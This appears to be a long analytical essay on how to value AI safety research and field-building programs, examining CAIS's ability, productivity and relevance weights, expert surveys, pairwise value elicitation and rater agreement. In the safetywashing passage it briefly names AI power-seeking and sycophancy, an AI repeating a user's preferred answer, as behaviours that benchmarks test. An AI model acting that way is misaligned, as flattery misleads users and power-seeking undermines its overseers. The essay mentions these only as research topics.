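Ability has much less effect in the evaluations of real programs. The student evaluation gives undergraduates and high school students average abilities of 0.9 to 1.1, and PhD students in the university group 1.5. Participants in the programs for professionals all have an ability of 1. The hypothetical PhD student, at 10, is rated nearly seven times as able as the PhD students in the university group.

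Publication counts suggest that 10 times the average is high, though some researchers reach it. According to Inside Higher Ed, the most productive tenth of academics in 11 European systems produce 45.9% of research output, or 4.6 times the average per person. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, found that 20% of computer science professors in their North American sample wrote about half of the papers, or 2.5 times the average per person. Someone at 10 times the average would be far above most of the top tenth. The most productive European academics also worked much longer hours, which the QARY should count as extra labour, not as ability.

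Two reasons support a higher number. Professors are already a selected group, so ten times the average of the whole machine learning community is easier to reach than ten times the average professor. Paper counts also leave out differences in quality, which may be larger than differences in quantity.

A funder still has to find these people in advance. According to a footnote in the student evaluation, ability might reasonably vary by several orders of magnitude once publication records exist, but nobody could be nearly so confident beforehand. A new PhD student gets the same weight of 10 as an established scientist, despite having very little record to judge.

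The audit of talent programs cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating on a ten-point scale hardly changed, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so the early ratings had some value. But the two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average", and assigning a weight of 10 correctly depends on recognizing exactly these people. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* adds that people who do poorly in one role may do well in another that looks similar. If so, one fixed ability weight for a whole career poorly describes even someone whose past work is well known.

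It isn't clear how the published code handles ability either. One reader looked for the factor of 10 and found that every parameter file set the ability variables to 1, and the code calculated an average ability of 1. The reader asked where the 10 came from, and nobody answered in the thread. The hypothetical grants may have separate settings somewhere. But if their ability weight were 1, the scientist's year would be worth 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and the stipends would look twenty times as cost-effective as funding a scientist directly, instead of twice as cost-effective.

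### Productivity over a career

The productivity weight follows a curve over time, and the models use nearly the same curve for everyone apart from differences in age. Way and colleagues tested whether researchers share such a curve, using more than 200,000 publications matched to the careers of 2,453 computer science professors. Average output rises for about five years after a professor's first appointment, declines slowly for another five and then stays roughly level.

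Few individual professors follow this pattern. For the 1,091 who had worked for 10 to 25 years, Way and colleagues tested whether a line that could change slope once fitted each person's yearly output better than a single straight line. It did for only a third of them. The researchers could confidently identify the familiar rise and decline in just a fifth of professors.

Individual departures from the average curve matter less for a large program than for a single grant. QARYs are additive, so an accurate average curve can give the right total for a hundred students even if none of them follows it. For one scientist, the curve does little to predict whether next year will be productive.

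Even for a large program, though, multiplying averages works only if the weights are unrelated. Suppose one student has an ability of 1.8 and a 90% chance of staying in AI, and another has an ability of 0.2 and a 50% chance. The average ability is 1 and the average chance is 0.7, so the product of the averages is 0.7. But multiplying each student's ability by their chance of staying gives 1.62 and 0.1, which average 0.86. The model therefore undervalues the program if abler people are more likely to stay, and overvalues it if companies outside AI hire the ablest away.

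Way and colleagues' data exclude professors who had retired or left academia before 2011, so their curve describes people who stayed. It is still a reasonable basis for the productivity weight, since the QARY accounts for departures separately. In the models, the probability of staying in AI follows an S-shaped curve, and estimating it would require separate data.

### A simpler calculator

A much simpler method adjusts years of labour only for experience. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, uses it in a calculator for students considering a career in the field. The calculator counts each of a researcher's first two years as 0.30 of an average year, each of the next two as 0.70, and each later year as 0.80. Hazem expected to graduate in May 2029 and to have 3.6 working years before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), when the calculator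 assumes that safety careers end. Those years count as 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70, or about 1.7 average years.

Unlike most of the CAIS weights, the 0.30 comes from publication data. Hazem cites a finding by Kyvik (1989) that the less productive half of researchers at Norwegian universities wrote about 15% of the output, or 0.30 times the average per person. But Kyvik studied tenured faculty, and Hazem assumes without evidence that junior researchers produce about as much as the less productive half of that group. The European figures in Inside Higher Ed would give a lower multiplier, since the less productive half wrote 8.5% of the articles, or 0.17 times the average per person. Using 0.17 for the first two years reduces the total from 1.7 to 1.5.

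The length of the career matters much more. If AGI arrived at the start of 2040, the same student would have about 10.6 working years, worth 7.3 after the adjustment. If it arrived two years earlier than the calculator assumes, the total would be about 0.5. The calculator's date came from a forecast that Hazem attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety and dated January 2026. A member of the group replied that it had made no such forecast and that its published timeline was from 2023. In May 2026, Hazem added a correction, said that other numbers were probably wrong too, and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

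The calculator's adjusted years differ from QARYs because they leave out role and relevance and apply no discount before the cut-off date. With a 20% discount from April 2026, when the post appeared, the student's 1.7 years fall to about 0.5. That total is for a scientist of average ability working on adversarial robustness. An engineer on the same topic would total 0.05, and a scientist working on trojans would total 5.

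Neither method accounts for research that does harm. Michael Dickens, commenting on the calculator, called this its biggest omission and argued that much past safety research had made AI easier to commercialize and so sped up its development. Every weight in the QARY formula is zero or positive, so a year of such work can never lower a researcher's total. An evaluator who agrees with Dickens would have to give some topics a negative relevance weight.

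## How relevance weights are assigned

The CAIS models use these relevance weights:

| Topic | Relevance weight |
|---|---|
| Topics with little bearing on safety | 0 or 0.1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1 |
| Trojans | 10 |
| Power aversion | 100 |

Research on power aversion looks for ways to keep AI systems from seeking power. Under CAIS's weights, which are its own judgement, one year of a scientist's work on power aversion counts as much as 100 years of equally able work on adversarial robustness. The right weights can also change over time. In 2023, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* predicted that work on power-seeking and deception would become more relevant once language models were commonly used as agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

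### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Most programs change what people work on only slightly, so the models use averages. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a $65,000 prize competition at a machine learning conference. CAIS assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were equally likely to be working on trojans or on topics with a weight of 0.1. Their average relevance before the competition was therefore:

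**0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05**

Afterwards, 2% of their research shifts to trojans:

**0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15**

The gain is 0.1 instead of 0.2 because half of the research that "shifts" was already about trojans, so only 1% of the total changes topic. During the competition, entrants work only on trojans and their relevance briefly rises to 10. In the model, the engineers who entered don't change topic afterwards.

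CAIS also modelled a hypothetical version of the trojans competition that focused on power aversion and offered $15,000 less in prize money. It scores 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the real competition. CAIS says the more relevant topic makes the benefits ten times greater, but the total benefit is 19 times greater (490 QARYs compared with 26). The rest of the difference may come from what entrants were researching before. If hardly any of them already worked on power aversion, moving 2% of their research to it would add about 2 points of relevance, twenty times the gain from the trojans competition.

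### How the modellers knew who changed topic

People with experience running the programs said which topics they thought participants worked on before and afterwards, and CAIS supplied a relevance weight for each topic. To estimate average relevance, the modellers multiplied each topic's share by its weight and added the results.

In the comments on the evaluation of programs for professionals, a reader asked how anyone knew how many "conversions" a conference event had produced. The modellers described this method, said it was far from perfect, and said they would want to survey participants before and after in future. They added that the comparison between programs didn't depend much on conversions, because the effect on relevance differed between programs by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and average role weight by a factor of about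 7.

The reader replied that the ranking would surely change if workshops converted a hundred times as many people as social events, or the reverse. This objection is right, because the factor of 2 is itself one of the practitioners' guesses. The social event scores about nine times as high as the workshop, so the two would score the same if the workshop's effect on relevance, relative to the social event's, were about nine times larger than assumed.

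In the model's code, the social event raises the average attendee's relevance from 0.206 to 0.257, which one reader thought was a lot for a social. With about 312 expected attendees, the total gain is the same as if one or two of them had permanently switched from irrelevant topics to trojans. CAIS counted roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. In the model, the event produces about half a QARY per attendee and costs about $17 per attendee.

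The evaluation recommends the better method of comparing participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group. This could work for a course that changes the careers of a tenth of its students. It would have trouble detecting one or two such changes among 312 people, because many researchers change topics every year for other reasons.

### Why this weight matters so much

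With CAIS's default values, relevance affects every program's score similarly. Adding ability and relevance multiplies student programs' scores by about 4 to 9 and professional programs' scores by 5 to 8. Little of this increase comes from ability, and the order of the programs hardly changes.

The uncertainty is much larger than these differences. According to both evaluations, plausible views about relevance could change a program's final impact by three orders of magnitude. This is because the chance of a conversion and the weight of the new topic enter the model only as a product, so a 10% chance of moving someone from 0 to 100 has the same value as a 1% chance of moving them from 0 to 1,000. If one evaluator thinks a course has a 1% chance of moving a student from 0 to 10, the expected gain is 0.1. If another thinks it has a 10% chance of moving the student from 0 to 1,000, the expected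 gain is 100. Their estimates of the chance differ by a factor of 10 and their weights by a factor of 100, so their expected gains differ by a factor of 1,000.

If two courses both move people from equally irrelevant topics to trojans, a funder choosing between them doesn't need to know whether trojans should have a relevance weight of 10 or 2. The weight matters when the courses lead to different topics.

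### Asking specialists

Surveys could replace one organization's judgement with that of many researchers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked specialists about 105 areas of technical research. Respondents said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew well. The first was that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score of up to 25:

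| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Relative to adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 2.2 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 2.1 |
| Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 1.5 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 1 |
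| Optimization and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 0.5 |

The specialists agree with CAIS that trojans, also called backdoors, are a more promising topic than adversarial robustness, but they put the factor at 1.4 instead of 10. With a relevance of 1.4, the able scientist's year on trojans in the CAIS models would be worth 12 QARYs instead of 84.

That substitution would be a mistake because promise scores don't measure how much more valuable one area is than another. A respondent who strongly agrees that two areas would significantly reduce risk gives both a 5, even if one would remove half the risk and the other a fiftieth. Scores in the ranking run only from 4.67 to 21.25, and no answers could have produced a ratio above 25. The survey therefore supports CAIS's order for these two topics but provides very little evidence about the size of the gap.

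The samples are also small. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and only four rated adversarial robustness. The top area's perfect importance score comes from three people. Respondents chose which areas to rate, so they may have favoured their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous.

A newer ranking has a scale closer to what a relevance weight needs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had 14 experts at a workshop rate the importance of AI security projects from 1 to 5. They then converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, based on the wording in the scoring guide. If ten experts all rate a project 4 and three of them then change their rating to 5, the average on the original scale rises only from 4 to 4.3, but the converted average rises from 10 to 37. Those three experts supply 30 of the 37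 points. Scales with tenfold steps can express large differences between topics, but they also give most of the influence to the most enthusiastic raters.

Gekker and colleagues divide a project's importance score by the effort it needs and by one plus the number of existing efforts. A shared collection of security resources ranks as the most cost-effective project even though its importance score is only 8.75, compared with 36.83 for methods of auditing AI companies. CAIS does not use a separate term for how crowded a topic is. If its relevance weights already account for crowding, an evaluator who also lowers the counterfactual share of work on crowded topics would penalize that work twice.

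Some large surveys don't measure relevance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe different AI risks are, but not how well anyone could reduce them. A severe risk should still get a low weight if research can't do much about it. The experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about some other risks, which the study attributes to the lack of past cases for estimating how often they occur.

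Surveying more people from the same community may not add much either. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers could predict quite accurately how promising their colleagues would consider each research direction. The same researchers generally didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment. An evaluator can probably find out what the field believes without a large survey, but it is harder to find out whether those beliefs are right.

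### Rubrics and AI scoring

A published rubric defines what each score means. The Unjournal (2026), an organization that commissions public evaluations of research, has a prototype in which AI models score papers from 0 to 10 on five criteria. For relevance to global decisions, a 9 or 10 means the paper directly informs an active decision by a major funder or policymaker, and the rater can name the organization. A 1 or 2 means the paper has no clear connection to such decisions. Outsiders can check whether a paper informs a named organization's decision much more easily than whether research on trojans deserves a 10.

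Unlike a research unit, which multiplies by relevance, The Unjournal adds relevance to its other criteria. Relevance makes up 40% of the score for prominent work and 30% for other work. A prominent paper that scores 1 for relevance and 10 for everything else would still get 64 out of 100, whereas it would lose nine tenths of its value if relevance were a multiplier. Adding is reasonable because The Unjournal uses the scores to decide which papers to evaluate, and a flawed but famous paper may deserve an evaluation more than a sound but obscure one. But the scores would make poor relevance weights for a funder who wants to know what a paper is worth.

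AI models could help more with CAIS's estimates of what people work on than with its other input. In *PaperScout* (2026), three language models rated papers' relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and their ratings agreed well with human ones. Relevance here means being about the same subject. Such a model could sort ten years of participants' papers into trojans, power aversion and other topics, which would replace the practitioners' guesses.

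A language model wouldn't supply the weights. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared scores from language models with those of experts and found an average difference of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale, even though the experts largely agreed with each other. If each point were a factor of ten, that would be an error of a factor of 10 to 100. The study suggests that the models lacked worked examples or a detailed rubric, so better instructions might close much of the gap. The Unjournal adjusts its AI scores using 353 past decisions by its own staff, which brings the scores closer to the staff's judgement, including any mistakes in it.

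### Research that also advances capabilities

If some safety research speeds up AI development, as Dickens argued, an evaluator needs a way to tell which topics deserve a negative weight.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, most of them at CAIS, looked for a way to separate safety progress from general progress. They gave 26 chat models a capability score, based on the component that explained most of the variation in their results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. Some of the correlations were:

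| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −46% |
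| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By this measure, the first four safety benchmarks are hardly distinct from tests of capability. A company could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

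A high correlation is a reason for a weight near zero. If a score rises whenever developers train a better model, research aimed at raising it adds little that wouldn't have happened anyway. A negative weight needs a stronger argument, because the research would have to do more harm by speeding up capabilities than it does good. The correlations can't show this, since they compare finished models and don't measure what any research project contributed. The negative figure for power-seeking gives some support to CAIS's interest in power aversion, because it suggests that greater capability won't fix the problem by itself, but it doesn't show that the weight should be 100.

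Ren and colleagues are especially critical of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't fully check. They argue that many of its methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge, is one approach to scalable oversight. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated it well above adversarial robustness. One funder might therefore give a year of work on debate a weight of 1.5, and another a weight of 0 or less.

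One respondent raised the same worry about the survey's top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities, saying that the dual-use advances it would make possible could offset its safety benefits. The survey couldn't record that view as a negative number because the lowest possible promise score is 1. Gekker and colleagues' scale goes below zero, but only to −10, while the best rating is worth 100. If nine out of ten experts gave a project the lowest rating and the tenth gave it the highest, its average would be +1.

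Subtracting harms makes a total much less stable. Suppose an hour on trojans does 10 units of good and 8 units of harm, for a net weight of 2. The able scientist's year is then worth 17 QARYs instead of 84. If the harm is really 12, the weight is −2 and the same year is worth −17. Raising the harm estimate by 50% turns a useful grant into a damaging one, whereas a 50% error in a positive multiplier would change the total by only 50%.

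### Do the weights only restate a worldview?

A sceptic could say that CAIS gives power aversion a weight of 100 because it already believes that power-seeking AI is a central danger, and that the model then gives higher scores to programs that lead people to study it. Researchers with other concerns would choose very different weights. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of AI safety and AI ethics papers and found that the two fields work on distinct problems. Ethics research mostly studies bias, fairness and other effects of AI on people and society, while only the safety papers used terms for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks. An ethics researcher might reasonably give an audit of a hiring system a weight of 10 and trojans a weight of 0.1.

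*Whose Safety?* (2026) criticizes where the safety field draws its boundaries. Of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 72% were on interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find flaws) or alignment training. About 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system, although most research documenting harm to Black communities uses these kinds of evidence. Someone persuaded by this criticism would give the highest weights to different topics, rather than just lowering the weight for trojans from 10 to 5.

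Relevance weights based on surveys of specialists still depend on a view of what safety means, because people who answer a survey about AI safety have usually accepted one already. O'Brien and colleagues set out to cover fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability in their survey, but every area in those four categories received too few ratings to be ranked.

The relevance weights reflect CAIS's worldview, but they don't determine the results alone. In the student evaluation, the fellowship for high school students gained more than any other program from the step that added ability and relevance, mainly because of relevance. It still finished last, at 4.7 QARYs per $1 million, largely because it cost $9 million.

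CAIS responds to disagreement about relevance by saying that its models make the effect of alternative views clear. This works well for people who share a goal. Suppose one course moves five researchers from irrelevant topics to trojans, and another, at the same cost, moves two to power aversion. Under CAIS's weights, the first course scores 50 points and the second scores 200. Someone who thinks power aversion is only twice as relevant as trojans would prefer the first. That person and CAIS only have to settle whether an hour on power aversion is worth more than two and a half hours on trojans, and they can do that without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

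An evaluation that leaves out the relevance weight still depends on the research topic. Holton's comparison of AI Safety Camp with the CAIS programs, in a comment on *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, didn't specify what the camp's researchers would work on. The result of 333 QARYs per $1 million is right for the reference topic, but it would rise to 3,330 if equally able researchers worked on trojans.

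Outside readers have had trouble seeing what the inputs to the CAIS models are based on. One reader of the student evaluation asked which critical inputs were CAIS's own views and which were evidence gathered by the programs, such as feedback surveys, and received no answer in the thread. Another reader, who had asked about conversions, said that the models could be used to turn intuitions into decisions but were less useful to outsiders who didn't know why the practitioners believed their numbers. Someone who rejects CAIS's weight for trojans can change it in the published code, but the 2% guess for how much research shifts is harder to replace, because that takes evidence about the participants.

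## How quality is rated and how far raters agree

Evaluators usually have no outcome to check a quality weight against, but they can check whether different people give similar weights and whether one person gives the same weight when asked in two ways. If the weights disagree, some must be wrong, but they may be wrong even when they agree, because raters can share a mistake.

### Asking for ratios

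For the 2022 comparison of research works, Sempere used an app that shows two works at a time. The rater enters how many times as valuable the first is as the second, such as 10 or 0.01. The app chooses the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting procedure. It sorts small groups of works, then merges the groups by repeatedly comparing the lowest work left in one with the lowest left in another. Fifteen works need at most 45 comparisons this way, whereas comparing every pair would take 105. Merge sort also prevents circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

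The ratios can still contradict each other. To put the works on one scale, Sempere gives a reference item the value 1, then follows every chain of answers that leads to it while moving only up or only down the ranking. His example has three chains from a work B to the reference item A:

- Through X and Y, the ratios are 3 (B to X), 2 (X to Y) and 10 (Y to A), so B is worth 3 × 2 × 10 = 60.
- Through N, the ratios are 5 (B to N) and 4 (N to A), so B is worth 5 × 4 = 20.
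- In a direct comparison, B is 25 times as valuable as A.

B's score is the geometric mean of the three values, the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. An ordinary average would be 35, but it depends on the direction of the comparison. If the same values are expressed as A's worth relative to B (1/60, 1/20 and 1/25), their ordinary average is about 1/28, which would make B worth 28 times as much as A. The geometric mean gives 31 in both directions.

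### Six researchers and fifteen works

The six researchers who took part, in March 2022, each spent one to two hours comparing the 15 works. They put the works in fairly similar orders. One exception was a forum post by Linch Zhang, who was among the six and ranked it well above where others did. (Zhang was harsher than most about another of his own posts.)

The ratios differed much more. Fin Moorhouse valued the top work at about 126,000 times the bottom one (5.1 orders of magnitude), and Gavin Leech at about 4 trillion times (12.6 orders of magnitude). The group's average was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

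Two people with the same ranking but different ranges can disagree about what to fund. If each spaced the 15 works evenly on a log scale, each work would be worth 2.3 times the one below it with Moorhouse's range and 7.9 times with Leech's. Five works of one rank would then be worth more than one work of the next rank up with Moorhouse's range, but less with Leech's.

A commenter defended the wide range by arguing that a short wiki page has 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, concerns an issue at least 1,000 times less important and contains 1,000 times fewer new points, for a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. I doubt that expected values differ this much. If the page had even a one in a billion chance of prompting work as valuable as the book, that chance alone would make it worth a billionth of the book, a hundred times more than the commenter's figure. One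 participant admitted having very little intuition for such numbers, because most of the impact of research depends on whether something specific happens, such as a funder changing a decision after reading a report.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Those ratings imply that the first is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when Yagudin compared the two directly, he said 33. Leech tried hard to be consistent, yet one set of his comparisons implied that one work was 10 times as valuable as another, while a different set implied 50,000 times for the same pair.

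Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined estimates as a unit of research value, with forecasters predicting how the group would value new projects. The results made him more sceptical that even the combined opinion was a good guess at the truth, and he decided to improve the method first. He also noted that people would probably be more consistent if they spent longer on their estimates.

### Fitting a model to the answers

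Sempere's averaging counts a chain of three answers as heavily as one direct answer, although every link in the chain brings its own error. The statistical model that Jonas Moss fitted to the same data handles this better. In outline, it treats each answer as a noisy measurement of the distance between two works on a log scale:

**log(answer) = log(value of first work) − log(value of second work) + random error**

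The reference item has a log value of 0. The best estimates minimize the squared errors across all the answers. A commenter on Sempere's experiment had suggested much the same calculation.

For Yagudin's four answers, the geometric mean of the two routes, 400 through the chain and 33 directly, is about 115. Least squares spreads the contradiction evenly over the four answers, changing each by a factor of 1.9, and gives about 62. This result is closer to the direct answer because the chain combines the errors of three answers.

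The model also estimates the size of the errors, so it can put an interval around each value. A weight of 3 is much more useful to a funder if the interval is 2 to 5 than if it is 0.1 to 90. However, the interval for one rater covers only random error, so a rater who consistently exaggerates the differences between works would get narrow intervals around the wrong values.

In a follow-up post, *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics*, Moss (2022) distinguishes binary comparisons (would you rather lose an arm or a leg?) from graded ones (how many times worse would it be to lose an arm?). Economists mostly use binary comparisons, which are easier to answer but can't properly measure how much better one option is. If all six researchers prefer a book to a forum comment, their choices don't show whether the book is worth ten comments or ten million. An additive unit needs that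 ratio, so it requires graded questions.

### What "value" has to mean

Some of the disagreement in March may have arisen because some participants weren't sure what Sempere meant by "value". The word could mean at least three things. Total value is everything the work leads to. Counterfactual value is the part that would not have happened without the work. Shared value divides the total among everyone who could claim credit, for instance with the Shapley value.

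Suppose paper A contains a result worth 100, but a second team would have published the same result a month later, and the delay would have cost only 2. Paper B contains a result worth 20 that nobody else would have found. Three raters who agree on all of these facts could still give very different answers:

| Meaning of value | Paper A | Paper B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 20 | 5 |
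| Shared | about 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Counterfactual | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |

The three raters' answers differ by a factor of 50, and one of them prefers B. Discussing the papers further wouldn't help until the raters noticed that they were answering different questions.

The right meaning depends on how the evaluator will use the answer. Research units already include a counterfactual share, so raters should compare total value for work on the same topic. If they have already marked paper A down because of the second team, multiplying by a counterfactual share of 0.02 marks it down again. Sempere described the March estimates as relative counterfactual values of works on many different topics, so they would make poor quality weights in that formula. He later suggested asking about quality, value and counterfactuals separately.

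### Nine grants

Sempere defined the question more carefully in September 2022. He asked six researchers, four of them from the March group, to estimate the relative counterfactual value, judged with hindsight, of nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made in 2018. He asked about the grants rather than the projects because some projects could have found money elsewhere. He chose counterfactual values over Shapley values because estimating the latter is "a headache".

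Participants first valued the grants with the app, which now accepted 90% intervals as well as single numbers, and then with the tree of reference grants described earlier. The two intervals that one person gave for the same grant often did not overlap, as if someone had said 10 to 100 and then 500 to 1,000. This should be rare if each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Sempere was very surprised, and suspected that some intervals were too narrow because participants had estimated a grant's average expected value instead of the range of values it might have had.

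The app's arithmetic also failed for some grants, because participants thought a few might have done harm and a geometric mean doesn't work with negative values.

After seeing their two sets of estimates, participants gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 points of value among them. This time the estimates mostly agreed. For the grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, the six intervals were −16 to 54, 0.1 to 1,000, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90.

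All six intervals overlap between 48 and 54, but overlap is a weak standard of agreement. The interval from 0.1 to 1,000 is so wide that it would overlap with almost any estimate, and only the one from −16 to 54 allows for the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere also reported means before the discussion and medians after it. Medians are less affected by extreme possibilities, so some of the convergence may come from the change of statistic.

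The exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly 3 to 5 hours per grant. Sempere estimated that, at that rate, 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could evaluate every grant in effective altruism.

### Did discussion improve the estimates?

People who discuss a grant may converge because they learn the same facts, or because they defer to whoever sounds most confident. Sempere saw the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy and noted that deference can help if the group defers to the person who knows most. A commenter on the March experiment also favored discussion, because large disagreements often come from a fact that only one person knows, but added that it works less well when some people are more persuasive or have higher status. Sempere had also given everyone in the September group a briefing on the grants that included some opinions, so they could have converged on his mistakes.

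Sempere suggested comparing the group's estimates with those of people who had not joined the discussion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did something similar with research proposals in *TASTE*. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged 135 proposals written by an AI model, in sets of three that answered the same question. Four researchers independently scored each set, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers in different pairs should rise after discussion if discussion brings people closer to the truth, but there is no reason for it to rise if partners are only deferring to each other.

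Baig and colleagues report how often researchers preferred the same proposal as members of the other pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Across all judgements, agreement did not rise after discussion. Among judgements made with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, the difference could easily be chance. Baig and colleagues emphasize a rise from 53% to 68%, which compares all judgements before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it.

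Some evidence suggests that discussion did more than average out errors. When Baig and colleagues took confident judgements from before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's, agreement with the other pair was only 57%. Perhaps talking helps people recognize which of their opinions are well founded. An evaluator could therefore keep only the confident weights, but most papers would then have none.

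These results make the convergence in September look less impressive, though the two tasks differ. Sempere's group judged grants four years after they were made and could share information about real outcomes. The proposals were only plans, and researchers spent about ten minutes on each, including discussion.

An AI model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. In about a third, one researcher had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can resolve these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Researchers can still disagree on these points when they fully understand each other.

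Large differences in quality were easier to agree on. When a confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart on the five-point scale, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, although this left only 19 comparisons. For proposals that answered different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%. This may explain why the orderings in March were so similar, since almost anyone would rate Shannon's work above a forum comment. Funders usually have to compare work much closer in quality.

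### Percentiles with stated uncertainty

Under The Unjournal's *Guidelines for evaluators*, experts rate each paper on several criteria using percentiles from 0 to 100 rather than ratios. They compare the paper with all the serious research in the same area that they have come across in the last three years. They also give a 90% interval for the true percentile, which is the one they would choose with complete evidence, knowledge and wisdom.

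Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, measured agreement across 95 evaluations of 49 papers. He used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.667 for important decisions. He also counted how often one evaluator's best guess fell inside another's interval:

| Criterion | Alpha | Best guesses inside the other evaluator's interval |
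|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.54 | 56% |
| Overall quality | 0.52 | 65% |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.34 | 54% |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.19 | 51% |
| Open, replicable science | 0.03 | 39% |

Evaluators agree moderately about a paper's methods and overall quality, but far less about how much it advances knowledge or helps with global priorities. Funders who want to know a paper's impact probably care most about the last two.

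The intervals make it possible to measure overconfidence. Even if the 90% intervals were perfectly calibrated, fewer than 90% of the other evaluators' best guesses would fall inside them, because those guesses contain errors too. If two evaluators' errors are independent, equally large and follow a bell curve, about 75% should fall inside. On those assumptions, the intervals for overall quality should be about a quarter wider, and the intervals for criteria where about 50% fall inside should be about 70% wider. The Unjournal expected some overconfidence, writing in *Why these guidelines/metrics?* that even experts in quantitative fields may be "confidently wrong".

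Percentiles are not additive, so they need converting before they can serve as quality weights. *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) describes a paper on water treatment and child mortality that one evaluation team put at the 50th percentile and another evaluator put at the 85th. The team criticized the choice of studies and undisclosed departures from the original plan, whereas the other evaluator found no major technical problems. If the values of papers follow a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a paper at the 85th percentile is worth 11 times as much as one at the 50th. With a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, it is worth only 3.3 times as much. We can't tell from the evaluators' ratings which standard deviation is right.

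The scale also leaves little room to distinguish the best papers. With the wider spread, a paper at the 99.9th percentile is worth about six times as much as one at the 99th, but their ratings differ by less than one point. A few papers like these can make up most of an organization's total.

Raters with different opinions can also give similar ratings. Two evaluators of a report on the mental health charity StrongMinds rated it 85 and 87. One praised its rigour while noting some ad hoc adjustments, and the other called many of its decisions arbitrary and subjective.

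### AI models as raters

AI models are much cheaper than experts, so an evaluator could have them score every paper an organization has published. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same instructions as The Unjournal's evaluators and compared its ratings of 45 papers with theirs. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts and several models scored 50 AI-generated research proposals. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and a model chose between pairs of reports written by automated research systems. The table shows these results alongside those that Baig and colleagues found for AI safety proposals. Decimals are correlations, and percentages show how often two raters made the same choice.

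| Study | Human with human | AI with human |
|---|---|---|
| Klotzbücher and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| *IdeaScientist* | 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 58% | 68% |
| Baig and colleagues | 77% | 60% |

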